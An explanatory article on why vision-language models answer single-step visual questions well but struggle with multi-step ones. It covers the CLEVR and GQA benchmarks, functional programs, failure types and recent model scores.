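# The gap between single-step and multi-step visual question answering in vision-language models

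## What makes a question about an image atomic or compositional?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. One standard way to test a VLM is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers questions about an image. Some questions take one step, such as naming the colour of the only cube in a picture. Others require the model to use one object to find another, or to count two groups and compare the totals. A model may name colours and shapes correctly and still get the multi-step questions about the same picture wrong. Researchers disagree about why, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a VLM produces an answer and what a question requires it to do.

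### From pixels to an answer

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of Alibaba models with three parts: a vision encoder, a merger and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then applies self-attention, which updates each patch's numbers using those of all the others, so the result captures both local detail and the overall layout, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. The merger compresses this output into visual tokens, which are in the same format the language model uses for words.

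The compression can be heavy. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels, so two small objects can easily fall within the same token. Qwen3-VL merges only four neighbouring features into each token. It also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly inside the first three layers of the language model.

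The language model then works on a single sequence made up of the visual tokens, the words of the question, and a position from which the answer starts. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a smaller Qwen model. At every position, each layer uses attention to bring in information from other positions and a feedforward network to transform what is already there. The network has to determine which visual tokens belong to "the brown one", because no label in the sequence marks them.

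In direct answering, the model gives its final answer without writing intermediate steps. It must do all the finding and comparing the question requires within a fixed number of layers (36 in the model that Gupta and colleagues studied) before it produces the first word of the answer. With a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps first, and each word it writes becomes input for the words that follow. Qwen3-VL comes in "non-thinking" and "thinking" variants, which correspond roughly to these two ways of answering.

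### Scene graphs and functional programs

A scene graph is a structured list of an image's objects, their attributes and the relations between them. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Sarkar, Yu and Idris, 2025) defines it as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of objects and each edge in E joins two objects under a label such as "next to". *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) generated scene graphs at random and rendered each one as a picture of simple solids. Each graph therefore contains everything that a question about its picture can cover, and could replace the vision component of a question-answering system with what the paper calls "perfect sight". Scene graphs of photographs are not guaranteed to be this complete. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) started from annotations that an earlier project, Visual Genome, had collected for 113,000 images, and had to clean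 them up before building questions on them.

A functional program is the sequence of elementary operations that computes a question's answer from a scene. CLEVR's operations are small ones:

- *scene* returns all the objects in the image.
- *filter* keeps the members of a set that have a given attribute.
- *unique* takes a set with exactly one member and returns that member. Given any other set it fails, and the question counts as ill-posed.
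- *relate* takes one object and returns every object that stands in a given spatial relation to it.
- *query* returns an attribute of one object.

Further operations count a set, test whether it is empty, combine two sets, or compare two numbers or attributes.

An atomic question needs one visual step, such as naming the colour of the only cube. That question's CLEVR program has four operations (take the scene, keep the cubes, confirm that there is one, return its colour), but the model has to find only one object, using a description of that object alone. A compositional question needs several visual or logical steps, each using the result of earlier ones. This dependence is a better criterion than the number of operations, which varies with the set of operations each dataset defines and so is comparable only within a dataset. For example, "What color is the apple on the white table?" takes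 four operations in GQA (select the table, filter for white, relate to the apple on it, query the colour), but would take eight of CLEVR's finer operations.

The steps can branch instead of forming a single chain. One of CLEVR's sample questions, "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?", requires counting the large things and the metal spheres separately, then comparing the counts. Sarkar and colleagues illustrate compositional VQA with a question that has the same structure, about whether there are more red cubes than blue spheres.

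### One question, twelve operations

Another of CLEVR's sample questions is "What size is the cylinder that is left of the brown metal thing that ..." The last clause specifies which brown metal thing is meant. Suppose the image shows the eight objects below. CLEVR defines "left" along one fixed direction on the ground, set by the camera's line of sight, so one number per object is enough to tell which objects are left of which. Position 1 is furthest left.

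| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | purple | rubber | cube | 1 |
| B | small | green | rubber | cylinder | 2 |
| C | small | brown | metal | cube | 3 |
| D | large | red | metal | cylinder | 4 |
| E | large | brown | rubber | cube | 5 |
| F | large | blue | metal | sphere | 6 |
| G | large | brown | metal | cube | 7 |
| H | small | grey | rubber | sphere | 8 |

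The program starts from the end of the sentence, since the sphere has to be found before anything can be left of it.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| 2 | filter large | D, E, F, G |
| 3 | filter sphere | F |
| 4 | unique | F |
| 5 | relate left | A, B, C, D, E |
| 6 | filter brown | C, E |
| 7 | filter metal | C |
| 8 | unique | C |
| 9 | relate left | A, B |
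| 10 | filter cylinder | B |
| 11 | unique | B |
| 12 | query size | small |

The three *unique* steps correspond to the three uses of "the" in the question. Every descriptive word helps single out an object in this scene. Without "big", F and H would both be candidate spheres. Without "metal", C and E would both qualify at step 8, and without the closing clause, C and G would. Johnson and colleagues call a question degenerate if it contains an unnecessary reference, and their generator avoids such questions.

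The program determines the correct answer but does not describe how a network reaches it, and a right answer does not prove that the network followed the chain. If D were small, both cylinders would be small. Identifying the right cylinder would still require the whole description, but the four operations of "What size is the cylinder?" would be enough to get the answer "small". Johnson and colleagues use the term "effective question" for the shortest version of a question that still gives the right answer. In the scene as listed, their procedure removes nothing, so the effective question is the full one.

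### Five routes to the same wrong answer

Now suppose that a model looks at this scene and answers "large". At least five different faults could be responsible.

Perception means reading objects, attributes and positions from the image. If the model mistakes B for a large cylinder, it can do everything else correctly and still be wrong. This mistake is easy to make because CLEVR's two sizes are absolute, so a small cylinder near the camera can fill as much of the image as a large one at the back. The mistake can also have two different causes. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors in which the network never encodes the necessary visual evidence from errors in which it encodes the evidence but fails to use it. Only the first kind is strictly a failure to see.

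Grounding means matching each phrase of the question to the right object or region in the image. A model could recognize that E is brown rubber and C is brown metal but still match "the brown metal thing" to E. Two cylinders stand to the left of E, and the nearer one, D, is large.

Reasoning means computing the answer from known visual facts. We can test it separately by giving the model the table of objects instead of the picture. If the model compares the positions the wrong way round at step 9, it will search to the right of C, where the only cylinder is D, and answer "large" even though the table contains every fact it needs.

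*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines a composition failure using three separate calls to the same model about the same question. In the first, Extract, the model receives the image and the question and lists the visual facts needed for the answer. In the second, Solve, it receives the question and the correct facts, without the image, and computes the answer. In the third, Direct, it receives the image and the question and answers. Let E, S and D be 1 if the corresponding call succeeds and 0 if it fails. A composition failure occurs when E = S = 1 and D = 0. In the example, the model would list the relevant objects correctly and get "small" from a correct list, but still answer "large" when given the image and the question. Wang and colleagues relate this to the "compositionality gap" that Press and colleagues described in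 language models, which could answer the parts of a question but not the whole.

The same three calls also sort the remaining wrong direct answers. If E = 0, the error is an extraction failure, whatever the value of S. If E = 1 and S = 0, it is a solving failure. Extraction here is broader than perception because the model must both read the image and select what the question refers to, so a misread cylinder and a wrongly chosen brown cube can both give E = 0. The boundary between extraction and reasoning is also partly a matter of choice. The CLEVR questions that Wang and colleagues built require comparing, adding or subtracting the answers to two counting questions, so the counting itself is treated as extraction.

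The fifth fault is a language prior, a tendency to give the usual answer to a type of question whatever the image shows. Hudson and Manning point out that most tomatoes are red and most tables wooden, so a model can do well on questions about tomatoes and tables without using the image. If "large" were the more common answer to size questions in a model's training data, the model might give it here for that reason alone. Because priors produce right answers as well as wrong ones, they make the other four faults harder to measure.

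These names vary in meaning across the literature. Gupta and colleagues also use the terms "grounding failure", "reasoning failure" and "language-prior dominance", along with "attribute extraction failure", but they define all four by measurements inside the network. For example, "reasoning failure" means that wrong answers depend more strongly on the relevant object than right answers do. A reversed "left of" in the sense above would not necessarily produce that pattern.

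### Caption matching, the other "compositionality"

Many papers on compositionality in vision-language models test whether a model can match captions to images, not whether it can answer multi-step questions. Each example in *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. For example, one caption describes a tree in a shopping cart, and the other describes a shopping cart in a tree. A model earns the text score on an example if it picks the right caption for each image, the image score if it picks the right image for each caption, and the group score if it does both.

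*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a much larger test, ARO (attribution, relation and order). Its relation part shows one image with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the wrong caption by replacing, swapping or adding a single element. It uses a language model to write these captions, because earlier tests generated them by rules, and the results were often so absurd or ungrammatical that a program could spot them without seeing the image. *CompoSET* (2026) pairs each image with an edited copy that differs in one visual element, and changes the caption to match.

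Caption matching and multi-step question answering both require what is usually called binding, which here means attaching "brown" to the cube and not to the cylinder beside it. In caption matching, the caption already states the whole arrangement, and the model only has to choose it over another caption. Multi-step question answering also requires the model to work out intermediate results and produce an answer. In the worked example, step 8 has to find the object that step 9 uses, and the answer, "small", is not in the question.

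Many caption-matching studies also test a different kind of model, the dual encoder. A dual encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP converts the image and the caption separately into lists of numbers and scores how similar the two are. It produces no text, so it cannot answer a question and is not a VLM as defined above. Models that produce text can take the same tests indirectly. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, ask such a model whether the image shows what a caption states, and rank the captions by the probability it assigns to "yes". They also test each part of a caption on its own and again within the full sentence, and call the loss between the two the integration gap. This gap resembles a composition failure, but it concerns recognizing a stated fact inside a longer description, whereas a composition failure concerns computing an answer.

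"Compositional" has two further uses. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu et al., 2025) applies it to methods. A compositional method works through explicit intermediate steps, while a "monolithic" one maps the image and question straight to an answer. A monolithic model can still be given a compositional question, as happens in direct answering. The second use is in "compositional generalization", which the paper calls systematic generalization. This means handling new combinations of attributes or operations that a model met separately in training. A model that has seen purple cubes and green cylinders, but never a purple cylinder, needs to generalize in this way even to answer an atomic question about a purple cylinder's colour.

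## What did CLEVR test, and what did it find?

By 2016 several large datasets paired photographs with questions people had written about them, but a system could score well on these datasets with little visual reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one of them, VQA-v1, about 56% of yes/no questions have the answer "yes", and the most common answer to number questions is "2". Johnson and colleagues point out that people tend to ask "What covers the ground?" about snowy pictures, so a system can learn to answer "snow" without using the image. Wrong answers were also hard to interpret, because they could come from failed recognition, faulty reasoning or missing everyday knowledge.

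Johnson and colleagues designed CLEVR (Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning) to prevent such shortcuts and to show which kinds of step a system gets wrong. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching it.

### A million questions about simple solids

CLEVR contains 100,000 computer-rendered images, each showing three to ten objects. Every object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours, which allows 96 different kinds of object. The generator places objects at random, but no two may intersect, each must be at least partly visible, and the centres of any two must be at least a small distance apart in the image. Without that distance, some correct answers about "left" and "behind" would depend on differences in position too small to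 see.

The pictures are simple so that recognition will be easy. If a system can easily tell a red cube from a blue sphere, its wrong answers to questions about them are more likely to come from errors in reasoning. Each picture is also the only source of relevant information, because everyday knowledge doesn't suggest what color a rubber cylinder will be.

CLEVR's 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct, come from 90 question families. Each family combines one program template with about four sentence templates that word it differently. For example, one sentence template is for counting the things of a given colour and material. Filling in "red" and leaving the material blank produces the question "How many red things are there?" and a program with three operations: take the scene, filter for red, and count. A template can have up to 19 blanks, so 90 families can produce hundreds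 of thousands of different questions.

To make a question for an image, the generator picks a family, fills in the blanks and runs the resulting program on the scene graph to compute the answer. Most ways of filling the blanks would make the question ill-posed, for example because "the cube" fits several objects, or degenerate, because a reference is unnecessary. The generator therefore fills the blanks one by one instead of trying every combination, and abandons a partial question as soon as the scene rules it out, for example when the question mentions a sphere and there is none.

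The generator also uses rejection sampling, discarding some candidate questions so that the possible answers within each family are about equally common. This works less well for counting questions. An image has at most ten objects and a question usually concerns only some of them, so high counts are rare and the generator can only reduce the imbalance.

### Naming attributes and comparing them

Johnson and colleagues tested six systems. None was a VLM in today's sense, because each picked its answer from a fixed set instead of generating text. CLEVR has only 28 possible answers: the numbers from zero to ten, "yes", "no", and the names of the sizes, colours, shapes and materials. The systems learned from CLEVR's own training set of about 700,000 questions, so their scores measure performance after extensive training on this kind of problem.

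The best system combined a convolutional network, a recurrent network and spatial attention. The researchers used a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs, without adjusting it, to convert the image into a 14 by 14 grid. The recurrent network processed the question word by word and condensed it into a list of numbers. Spatial attention then used the question to weight the grid cells, so that those showing the relevant object could count most, and a classifier chose an answer from the result.

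Two of the six systems were baselines that never saw the image. One always gave the most common answer to that type of question, and the other used only a recurrent network that read the question. For a human score, the researchers put 5,500 random test questions to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the majority answer of three workers. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, group the scores by type of question, in percent:

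| Question type | Most common answer | Question only | Best system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query an attribute | 36.0 | 36.8 | 85.3 | 95.0 |
| Compare two attributes | 51.3 | 51.8 | 52.3 | 96.0 |
| Count | 34.6 | 41.7 | 52.2 | 86.7 |
| Does it exist? | 50.2 | 61.1 | 71.1 | 96.6 |
| Compare two counts | 51.0 | 69.8 | 73.5 | 86.5 |
| All questions | 41.8 | 46.8 | 68.5 | 92.6 |

The best system could usually name an object's size, colour, material or shape, even when finding the object took several steps. But it did no better than chance when asked whether two objects had the same size or colour. People found the two tasks about equally easy.

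Johnson and colleagues suggested that the attention mechanism could not attend to two objects at once, and that such systems needed a short-term memory to hold one object's attribute while looking up the other's. Later experiments by several of the same researchers weakened this explanation. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) tested two rebuilt versions of the attention system. With a single linear layer choosing the answer, the system again scored between 50% and 56% on attribute comparisons. With the same kind of attention and a deeper classifier, it scored between 70% and 72%. A linear layer only adds up weighted evidence, but whether two values match depends on both together. The first version may therefore have been unable to compare the values, rather than unable to look at both objects.

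Santoro and colleagues retrained the attention system, including its image network, with better settings, and it reached 75% on attribute comparisons. The chance-level result was therefore partly due to how the 2016 system was set up. Both improved versions were still more than 20 points below people. Specialised systems soon closed that gap and reached near-perfect CLEVR scores.

The retraining also raises doubt about whether simple pictures isolate reasoning. The image network used in 2016 had been trained on photographs, so some errors that look like faulty reasoning may have been faulty perception of unfamiliar, plastic-looking solids. Santoro and colleagues changed the settings and the image training at the same time, so their result does not show how much each contributed. They attributed the difficulty to relating objects rather than to vision or language, because their system did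 well with very simple vision and language components.

Systems were also weak at counting, where the best scored 52%, only ten points above a baseline that read the question without seeing the image. Scores were higher for comparing two counts, but the same baseline got 70% there. Balancing the answers had not removed a clue in the wording: a description with more adjectives tends to fit fewer objects, so a system can often guess from the phrases alone that there are fewer "large red cubes" than "metal things". The clue is less useful for questions about whether two counts were equal. On these, the baseline scored 63% and no system that saw the image did better. People scored 79%, their lowest result on any question type.

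Because each question comes with its program, Johnson and colleagues could also compare questions that differ in one respect. Among attribute queries with a single relation, the best system answered 93% correctly when the relation was spatial, as in "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" It answered 78% correctly when the relation was a shared attribute, as in "What color is the cube that is the same size as the sphere?" The spatial question requires only the sphere's position, while the other requires reading the sphere's size and then finding a cube that matches it.

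Accuracy also depended on whether a question's program was a chain or a tree. An example of a chain is a question about the cubes to the right of the sphere that is left of the red thing. If the question is instead about the cubes that are both right of the sphere and left of the red thing, the program is a tree, and the system must combine the results of two searches. On attribute queries with two spatial relations, the best system scored 92% on chains and 74% on trees. On counting questions, it scored 55% on chains and 48% on trees, where the blind baseline scored 50%.

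The system scored 93% on queries with one spatial relation and 92% on chains with two, so the extra relation seems to have barely reduced its accuracy. This is puzzling, because accuracy should have dropped further if several steps are harder than one.

### Questions that are shorter than they look

Many long questions in CLEVR can be answered without all of their steps. To measure this, Johnson and colleagues removed operations from a question's program for as long as the answer stayed the same. They called what remained the effective question, and the number of operations in it the question's effective size.

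The paper's example question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The scene has three objects: a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it, and a large brown cube at the back. The question is not degenerate, because there are two cubes and only the reference to the cylinder identifies which one is meant. However, both cubes are brown, so the answer is the same for either one.

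Removing operations can leave a program that refers to several objects where it should refer to one, so the procedure relaxes the rules. The *unique* operation passes on whatever set it receives. The *relate* operation accepts a set and returns everything that stands in the relation to any of its members, and *query* returns all the values it finds. The procedure then works outwards from the innermost operation:

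| Size | Operations in order | Objects that reach the query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | scene, filter cylinder, unique, relate behind, filter cube, unique, query colour | large cube | brown |
| 6 | scene, unique, relate behind, filter cube, unique, query colour | large cube | brown |
| 5 | scene, relate behind, filter cube, unique, query colour | large cube | brown |
| 4 | scene, filter cube, unique, query colour | both cubes | brown |
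| 3 | scene, unique, query colour | all three objects | brown and grey |

Without the cylinder filter, the program selects every object that is behind another object. These are the cylinder and the large cube, and the cube filter then removes the cylinder, so the answer stays the same. Without the *relate* operation, both cubes get through, but they have the same colour, so the answer still doesn't change. Only removing the cube filter changes it. The effective question is therefore "What color is the cube?", which has a size of 4 instead of 7.

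Much longer questions can likewise be answered in fewer steps than they contain. One asks for the shape of a large object and identifies that object through a chain of three others. In its scene, every large object to the left of any cylinder is also a cylinder, so a system can answer correctly without working out which cylinder the question refers to.

Johnson and colleagues found no relation between accuracy on attribute queries and the full size of the question, which ranged from 4 to 20 operations. Accuracy fell for every system, however, as effective size increased. They analysed questions with shared-attribute relations separately, because those never exceed ten operations and would have distorted the curve. On these questions, accuracy stayed level or rose with full size, and again fell with effective size.

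The researchers concluded that the systems struggled with long chains of reasoning. That is plausible, but a system that carried out the same few steps on every question could produce the same curve. When a question's effective size is small, many faulty procedures still lead to the right answer. In the example, a system that ignored the cylinder would answer "brown", and so would one that mistook "behind" for "in front of". As effective size grows, fewer faulty procedures work, so the system would get worse. The falling curve therefore fits both a system whose errors build up over a long chain and one that never attempts the chain. Under both explanations, a question's length is a poor guide to how much reasoning a correct answer takes.

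A question's full length can still matter when a system has not been trained on long questions. In their 2017 follow-up, Johnson and colleagues trained the attention system with the deeper classifier on only those question families that average fewer than 16 operations. It scored 74% on questions from those families and 64% on questions from longer ones. Further training on questions of all lengths raised its score on the longer families only to 68%. Long and short families may differ in the types of question they contain, so length may not fully explain the gap.

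### In front of the sphere, or just at the front

Spatial questions have their own shortcut. One CLEVR question is about the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. The front half of the image contains only one purple cube, so a system can find it by looking there, without locating the sphere or comparing positions.

To find all the questions with this weakness, Johnson and colleagues changed only the *relate* operation. In this example, the changed version ignores the sphere and returns every object in the front half of the image. If the answer stays the same, absolute position is enough to answer the question, and the researchers left that question out of a second analysis.

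On the questions that remained, the best system did significantly worse on attribute queries. On counting, no system beat the baseline that only read the question. On existence, none beat the baseline that always gave the most common answer. The remaining questions may be harder, but they are also, by construction, the ones on which the half-image rule gives the wrong answer, so a system that relied on the rule would do badly on them. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the systems had not learned what the spatial words mean. The result also suggests that the 93% on spatial queries came partly from using absolute position, since that figure included questions on which the rule gives the right answer.

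### New combinations of familiar parts

All the scores so far come from test images with the same mix of objects as the training images. To test compositional generalization, Johnson and colleagues made a variant called CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test), which limits the colours that cubes and cylinders can have. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B the two shapes swap colours. Spheres come in all eight colours in both conditions. A system trained on condition A is therefore trained on images of every colour and every shape, but not on any red cubes.

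The researchers trained the systems on condition A and tested them on both A and B. When asked for the colour of a cube or cylinder, the attention system scored 85% in condition A and 51% in condition B. When asked for the colour of a sphere, it scored 84% in both. It could evidently recognize all eight colours, but it had learned to expect certain colours on certain shapes.

The baseline that was given no image shows how strong that expectation could be. It scored 20% on the colours of cubes and cylinders in condition A, because knowing the shape narrows the choice to four colours. In condition B it scored 7%, which is worse than picking one of the eight colours at random. The attention system's 51% is well above this, so it was still using the image, but it often answered according to the expectation instead.

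Accuracy fell less on questions about material. The attention system's score on cubes and cylinders fell from 90% to 81% in condition B, even though these objects had colours that were new for their shape. Training had included both metal and rubber versions of each shape, so the correct answer did not conflict with anything the system had learned.

CoGenT tests new pairings of colour and shape, which can appear even in an atomic question, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding steps. Johnson and colleagues' explanation, in the 2017 follow-up, is that a model that never sees a red cube has no reason to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. Training the attention system further on 3,000 images from condition B raised its overall score in that condition from 69% to 76% but lowered its score in condition A from 80% to 76%. Researchers still use CoGenT. *Disentanglement-Based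 Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026), for example, evaluates a new training method on it.

Another test, *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019), keeps the same images but recombines the language. CLEVR uses phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" in some kinds of question but never in questions that compare two objects. *CLOSURE* adds questions that use such phrases where CLEVR never does, while keeping all the words and operations familiar.

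Two systems, FiLM and MAC, were highly accurate on CLEVR itself, where FiLM's reported accuracy is 97.7%. On the simplest of the new comparison questions, which have yes-or-no answers, they scored 66% and 65%, while guessing would score about 50%. Both did much better when the new question placed a spatial phrase inside a shared-attribute phrase, with FiLM scoring 93% and MAC 99%. On the other six kinds of question, MAC's accuracy was between 15% and 35% lower than on the most similar CLEVR questions. Training on 36 examples of each new kind of question raised MAC's average score on the simplest comparisons to 81%, but scores varied widely between training runs.

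Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, trained a second network to rearrange the objects in a scene so that a CLEVR system would change its answer to the same question. They used the question's program to reject any arrangement that changed the correct answer, and they kept all objects within CLEVR's normal boundaries. The network had access only to the tested system's answers, not its internal workings, but it still found arrangements that caused errors in systems that scored at or above the human level on the standard test. A system that reliably carried out the program's steps would have given the same answer before and after the objects moved.

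### What a CLEVR score cannot show

CLEVR's design makes it a clean test but also limits what can be concluded from its results. *VQA and Visual Reasoning*, a 2022 overview of datasets and methods, lists lighting, object diversity and ambiguous images as the main difficulties of real photographs that computer-generated scenes do not always reflect. CLEVR varies its lights and camera slightly, but it has no worn labels, crowds or half-hidden animals. Kabir and colleagues point out that a system can also overfit to the look of CLEVR's few kinds of object.

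CLEVR's language is just as narrow. To test how much this matters, Johnson and colleagues collected CLEVR-Humans for their 2017 follow-up. They asked workers to write questions about CLEVR images that would be hard for "a smart robot", and kept a question only if at least two of three other answers matched the intended one. The images and possible answers stayed the same. The attention system with the deeper classifier scored 73% on CLEVR's generated questions but 50% on the human-written ones. Training on some of the human-written questions raised the second score to 58%.

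The drop has more than one cause. Some questions use new words for familiar operations, such as "box" for a cube. People also use "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR's geometric definition, so a system can apply the definition correctly and still give the wrong answer. Other questions need operations that CLEVR does not contain, such as finding the object whose shape is unique in the scene.

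*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) compares CLEVR to a unit test, which checks that one component of a program works before it goes into the larger program. On this view, a low score is informative because a system that cannot compare two plain solids is unlikely to be able to compare two objects in a cluttered kitchen. A high score is much weaker evidence that a system can handle real scenes. When Johnson and colleagues released the dataset, they warned that a hand-built program with the rules of CLEVR's small world written into it might do well on every question and still be useless on a photograph.

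## How well do current models answer single-step and multi-step questions?

The usual account is that VLMs perform single visual steps reliably but fail when a question combines several. Two results from 2026 give opposite impressions of how well they handle these combined questions. Amjith (2026), in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small Alibaba model, answered 97.4% of 500 CLEVR questions correctly. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model from the same family, correctly answered only 37.5% of questions that combine two CLEVR counts. Both models answered directly, and the researchers gave neither model extra training on CLEVR.

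### Two scores on the same pictures

| | Amjith | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Images | CLEVR validation set | CLEVR validation set |
| Number of questions | 500 | 33,723 |
| Task | CLEVR's ordinary questions | two counts, then a comparison, difference or sum |
| Scoring rule | the reply contains the answer | the reply matches the answer exactly |
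| Score | 97.4% | 37.5% |

The scoring rules explain little of the gap. Amjith counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. That rule can count wrong replies as correct, because the letters of "no" also occur in "not" and "another". But Amjith requested only a direct answer in the prompt, so such errors were probably rare. Wang and colleagues required an exact match and treated badly formatted replies as wrong. When they rescored the replies to accept correct answers surrounded by other text, the 7B model's score rose only to 38.6%.

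Sample size doesn't explain it either. A score of 97.4% means 13 errors in 500, and a different random sample would probably change it by only a point or two. Amjith also trained the 3B model to answer CLEVR questions directly, and its average reward was already near 0.97 when training began.

The questions differ much more. CLEVR's ordinary mix includes many that ask for one attribute of one object, and even long ones can often be answered using only a short part of the question. Amjith gives "What shape is the matte object?" as an example of a question the model can already answer in a single step. Wang and colleagues combined two complete counting questions in each of theirs and prompted the model to answer without reporting intermediate values. Miscounting one object usually makes the sum or difference wrong. A second model, Molmo2-O-7B, scored 32.4% on the same questions.

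Part of the discrepancy remains unexplained. When Wang and colleagues asked the 7B model only to list the two counts, it got both right on 56.3% of the questions. About a quarter of CLEVR's ordinary questions ask for a count, so a random 500 would include roughly 120 of them. Even if all 13 of the 3B model's errors were on those questions, it would have counted correctly about 89% of the time. At that accuracy, a model would get at least one of two counts wrong on at most about 22% of pairs, but the 7B model did so on 44%. The prompts, the lenient scoring, or the choice of the 500 questions may account for the rest. Amjith does not describe how those questions were chosen.

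Another possible explanation is that Qwen was trained on CLEVR. The questions and answers in CLEVR's training and validation sets have been public for years, and Amjith did not test whether the model had been trained on them. That training would help more with CLEVR's own questions than with new combinations of them. Training on the combinations also helps. The 7B model scored 93.7% after Wang and colleagues trained it on 158,226 two-count questions, using only the final answers. The 37.5% is therefore a score without training on this kind of question, not a limit on what the network can compute before it writes its first word.

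The 97.4% score is above the human score of 92.6% in Johnson and colleagues' original study, which is good evidence that ordinary CLEVR questions have become too easy to separate current models. It is weak evidence that a model can combine steps in general. The 37.5% result does show trouble with an unfamiliar combination, but it doesn't distinguish wrong counts from correct counts that were combined wrongly.

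### Photographs and the GQA benchmark

Hudson and Manning's GQA is roughly equivalent to CLEVR, but with photographs instead of rendered solids. It has about 22 million questions, each with a functional program that runs on the photograph's scene graph. Hudson and Manning removed some of the questions with very common answers to weaken language priors, which left a balanced set of 1.7 million.

The programs can also be used to work out which answers follow from others. If the answer to "What color is the apple on the white table?" is "red", then the answer to "Is the apple on the table green?" must be "no". GQA uses these links to measure consistency. For each question a model answers correctly, GQA takes the model's accuracy on the questions whose answers follow from that question and its answer. The consistency score is the average of these accuracies. A model that reached a right answer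 by luck or by a language prior will tend to lose points, because the same luck has to hold for every question that follows.

In 2019 the best system that Hudson and Manning tested answered 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% for people and 42% for a system that read the question without the image. Its consistency, the share of implied questions it got right after answering the original question correctly, was 82%, compared with 98% for people.

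Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correct Answers*, tested ten newer models on much simpler judgments, using photographs with GQA annotations. The colour, material and size tasks used 96 photographs each, and the model had to choose between a true claim and a false one. The spatial relations task used 48 pairs of photographs, where the same left-or-right claim was true of one photograph and false of the other. Guessing would score 50% on all four tasks. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, in percent.

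| Model | Colour | Material | Size | Left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 97.7 | 92.4 | 77.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 83.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.9 | 96.1 | 81.0 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 95.6 | 78.4 | 69.8 |
| LLaVA | 94.5 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 52.0 |

Colour is close to solved, in line with the usual account, but size is not. Some of the size errors may occur because "large" is vague in a photograph. The left-or-right claims are the smallest possible compositional questions, because the model has to find two objects and compare their positions. On these claims, LLaVA did barely better than guessing, and GPT-4o scored 26 points lower than it did on colour.

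These judgments were also easy to disturb. When Ma and colleagues added a hint that swapped the two objects' roles, Qwen3's accuracy on the spatial pairs fell by 5.7 points, even though they had instructed the model to answer the question whether or not the hint was accurate. Scores also depended on how the researchers collected answers. A Llama model from NVIDIA scored 60.5% on the spatial pairs under one procedure and 24.2% under another that counted badly formatted replies as errors. Another of the ten models, Gemma4, scored below 50% on colour, material and size but 73% on the spatial claims. A model that can tell left from right can presumably also tell red from blue, so Gemma4's low scores probably also come from how the researchers read its answers.

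### Steps too simple to divide

Chae, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models*, looked for single steps that models get wrong. They divided the reading of school geometry diagrams into 36 skills that adults find trivial and that do not naturally break down further, such as naming a shape or judging whether two lines are parallel. Each of their 13,188 problems targets one skill as far as possible. They made 5,163 by hand and generated 5,400 with a program. For the other 2,625, they used an image generator to redraw program-made diagrams in varied styles while keeping the outlines.

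Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eleven models, with 72% overall. OpenAI's o3 scored 65%, GPT-4o 55% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 44%. To check that the generated problems were solvable, the researchers worked through 1,080 of them and got 99% right. The remaining 1% had diagrams missing some essential detail. The researchers are not an ideal human baseline because they designed the test, but their lead of more than 25 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro is large enough to allow for that.

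Most models did well at reading text, naming shapes and locating things in the image, but badly at judging angles, parallel lines and tangency (whether a line just touches a curve), even though people find these just as simple. The same skills tended to be hard across models. Accuracy also depended on drawing style, with o3 scoring 62% on the program-made diagrams and 50% on the redrawn ones.

Writing out intermediate steps helped little, which is expected if the problems have no such steps. On the handmade problems, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 62% to 64% but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 38% to 33%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, rising from 66% to 71% when allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning before the answer.

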